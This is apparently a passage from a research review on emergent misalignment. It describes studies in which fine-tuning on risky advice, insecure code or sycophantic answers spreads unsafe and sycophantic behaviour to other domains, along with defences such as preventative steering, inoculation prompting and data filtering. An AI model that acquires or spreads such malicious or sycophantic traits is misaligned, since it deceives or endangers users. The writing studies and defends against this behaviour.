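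If the first-order account is right, hidden states on the training prompts and on the general questions should move in related directions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared these movements in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. The researchers ran prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the change in the hidden state at the last prompt token. They then approximated the change on each evaluation prompt from the average change on the training prompts and the 128 directions in which those changes varied most. The cosine similarity between the approximated and actual changes was about 0.7 to 0.9.

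That is far above chance, since 128 random directions would give about 0.16 for a random vector in these models' 5,120 dimensions. But a high cosine doesn't show that the two sets of prompts moved the same way, because the rebuilding can use each direction with either sign. If the changes on training prompts vary between +1 and −1 along some direction, the method rebuilds a change of −1 on an evaluation prompt as easily as a change of +1. In another of their tests, which does depend on the sign, adding the average training change to the original hidden states on evaluation prompts brought them closer to the fine-tuned ones at the middle layer, though not always at the last.

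Zhang and colleagues also found that, at the middle layer, evaluation prompts followed the training prompts more closely when more of their hidden state before fine-tuning lay in the main directions of the training prompts' hidden states. This overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in how well the researchers could rebuild the change in a prompt's hidden state, while overlap with random directions explained 3 per cent. At the last layer, overlap with the main directions explained only 26 per cent. These results fit the earlier factorisation, in which each weight matrix contributes the dot product of its input vectors for the two prompts, multiplied by a backward factor that hidden-state overlap does not capture.

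These results do not show that the shared movement is related to misalignment. Training on good financial advice might also shift both sets of prompts together, because the answers share a style. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the shifts with those from a matched benign run, and they tested only one model family and fine-tuned only with LoRA.

### Predicting the spread to other domains

A developer would like to know, from how often a model misbehaves in the training domain, how often it will misbehave elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, with many different training settings, and measured the share of such answers in several others. The two rates followed a line after a probit transform:

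Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_train)

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9.

A simple model produces this pattern. Suppose a reply is unsafe when its score is above zero, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the average score starts at a in the training domain and b in another domain, and fine-tuning raises these averages by t and βt, the rates of unsafe replies are Φ(a + t) and Φ(b + βt). On probit axes, these rates lie on a line with slope β. A longer run increases t and moves the fine-tuned model along the line, but the slope changes only if the ratio of the two increases changes. To first order, that ratio comes from the interaction matrices. This is one possible explanation of the line, and Mukherjee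 and colleagues did not measure any Jacobians.

The results mostly fit this reading. The learning rate and the length of training moved models along the line. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay altered the slope for unsafe answers by at most 0.13. Freezing most of the layers had a larger effect, which makes sense because it removes terms from the interaction matrix. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. Across all models and domain pairs, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons.

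A lower slope is safer only once the model has learned the behaviour well. With α = −0.5, the rates in the other domain would be:

| Unsafe rate in the training domain | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 46% |

The depth of the trained layers made no such difference for sycophancy. Models trained on sycophantic legal or medical answers became about equally sycophantic in every domain tested, whether training changed the first layers or the last. The line also doesn't always predict a new model well. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers.

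Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the models more unsafe in other domains, even though it cannot change hidden states below those layers. Tracking a trait direction at a middle layer would therefore have missed the spread. It remains unclear why the slope depends on depth. Steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by adding a vector to its hidden states produced unsafe answers most often at the middle layers and did not reproduce the fall in slope.

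### Tracing a trait to training examples

The two-gradient formula for v·Δh(x′) can be run in reverse, to find which training examples push a trait direction most. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this with an influence function. Instead of asking how an example changes the loss on one test answer, they ask how it changes the projection of the hidden state onto a trait direction v. Apart from a sign, an example's score is

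∇_θ[v·h(x′)] · H⁻¹∇_θL(x)

They then simplify the score in steps. Replacing H with the identity gives vᵀJ(x′)J(x)ᵀg(x), the first-order formula again. Replacing the interaction matrix with the identity as well leaves v·g(x), which no longer depends on the test prompt. Two faster scores drop the gradient too. "Projection difference" compares the hidden states on the training answer with those on the model's own answer, and "vector filter" projects the hidden states on the training answer onto v. For 1,000 examples, the full score took 1,170 seconds, projection difference took 142 and vector filter took 57.

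To test the scores, they made four datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were bad, such as insecure code or wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. They ranked the examples, removed some and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the examples with the highest scores made the model less malicious in every case, and the full score worked best on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did nearly as well when the training data resembled the test questions. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on GSM8K, where the mistakes have little to do with malice on the surface, as one would expect from a score that leaves out J(x′). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Jacobians, because the full score also uses the inverse Hessian.

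On real data, the vector filter did best, though it takes the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its malice score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained only on the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, but its malice score was 0.8. A difference of 1.5 points is small, but the result suggests that the interaction matrix may not be worth computing when harmful examples look harmful.

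Vetter and colleagues traced traits back to ordinary web text. They used sparse autoencoders to compare models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice from the same domain, to cancel out changes due to the domain alone. Bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and safety. Some of these features controlled behaviour directly. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one of them made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after the most effective fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features they chose had such an effect, and how much a feature shifted during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it could steer the model.

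They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 features. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature raised that feature in 21 cases, but it did not make the models misaligned. For three of the features, a language model then cleaned up the documents and turned them into answers. Training on these answers produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned replies, in a run where 32 per cent of replies were incoherent. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents had more effect. The highest misalignment rate was 10.8 per cent, in a Gemma 2 9B run with 5.0 per cent incoherent replies. In Gemma 3 27B, such pairs produced up to 10.4 per cent misaligned replies, while pairs written from random documents produced 4.0 per cent at the same learning rate.

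So an example can raise a trait feature without making the model show the trait. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that answers in the usual format do this better than web pages. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of model-written text.

### Changing the gradient along a trait direction

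The evidence so far is mostly correlational, but Grant and colleagues intervened in the training signal while studying two defences that expose a model to a trait during training to stop the model from learning it. Preventative steering adds the trait direction to the hidden states during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to each training prompt, for example to be cruel, and omits it when the model is in use.

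Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both reduced the trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After three epochs on malicious replies, the model trained with neither method scored 91.7 out of 100 for "evil" on a separate set of questions. The score was 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. At the start of training, steering changed the average cosine between −g and the "evil" direction from 0.0122 to −0.0214, so the gradient pushed against the trait. Inoculation prompting only lowered it to 0.0023. The single-step measurements described earlier show that the hidden states respond too.

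To find out whether this part of the gradient matters, Grant and colleagues changed it directly during one epoch of training, without altering the hidden states. At every token and after every layer, they took the component of −g along the "evil" direction and forced it to point away from the trait, forced it to point towards it, or removed it. Forcing changes only the sign. With the trait along the first coordinate, a push of (0.02, 1) would become (−0.02, 1). These were the resulting "evil" scores:

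| Training data and defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away | Forced towards | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious replies, none | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Malicious replies, preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious replies, inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Normal replies, none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Doing the same along a random direction left the undefended model's score at 90 to 92. The sign of the component along the "evil" direction can therefore determine whether the model acquires the trait, even when the training data contains nothing malicious.

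In the last column, removing the natural component barely changed the score, which seems to contradict the claim that this component causes the trait. Part of the explanation may be that forcing the sign is a much larger intervention than it seems. Suppose the components at four tokens are 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to a push of 0.1 towards the trait. Removing them changes the total by only 0.1, but forcing them all to point away from the trait makes the total −1.5. The average cosine is only 0.0122, so many tokens probably do have a component that points away from the trait, and the natural push would then be small compared with the forced one.

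Another reason is that the interaction matrices can turn what remains of the gradient into movement along the trait direction. Either way, the experiment shows that a strong push along the trait direction is enough to control the trait, but it doesn't show that the model usually learns to be malicious through the natural push along that direction.

The strong push also made the models less coherent. When Grant and colleagues forced the gradient towards "evil" on malicious data, the coherence score dropped from 89.4 to 31.0. Forcing it away from "evil" lowered the score only to 81.8, but continuing either kind of training beyond one epoch moved the hidden states far along the direction and made the replies incoherent.

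Without any forcing, the gradient still helped predict which steering vectors would protect against which traits. Before training, adding the "evil" vector turned the gradient against both malice and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy vector turned it against sycophancy only. The protection followed the same pattern. On malicious data, the "evil" vector lowered the score from 91.7 to 44.5, while a stronger dose of the sycophancy vector lowered it only to 81.4. On sycophantic data, the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 94.1 to 56.2, and a stronger dose of the "evil" vector lowered it to 59.2.

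Across models and traits, however, a larger change in the gradient did not mean better protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the cosine about seven times as far as inoculation prompting, but the "evil" score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with the prompt. For hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering shifted the gradient strongly but reduced the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Qwen3-4B, the gradient pointed away from hallucination without any defence, but the model still learned to hallucinate almost every time.

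Inoculation prompting may work mainly by reducing the error. Before training, the malicious instructions lowered the average loss on malicious replies from 3.70 to 3.36, since a model told to be cruel assigns cruel replies a higher probability. The smaller the error, the less training changes the weights in any direction. Preventative steering at its usual strength raised the loss to 3.97, so a smaller error cannot explain both defences.

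Even the actual movement of hidden states is a poor way to rank the trained models by malice. On malicious text, three epochs of undefended training moved the layer-20 hidden states 5.7 towards "evil". Training with inoculation prompting moved them 2.2 towards it, and training with preventative steering moved them 7.0 away from it. Yet the two defended models scored almost the same for malice, and the one trained with steering still gave malicious answers, although its hidden states were farther from "evil" than the original model's.
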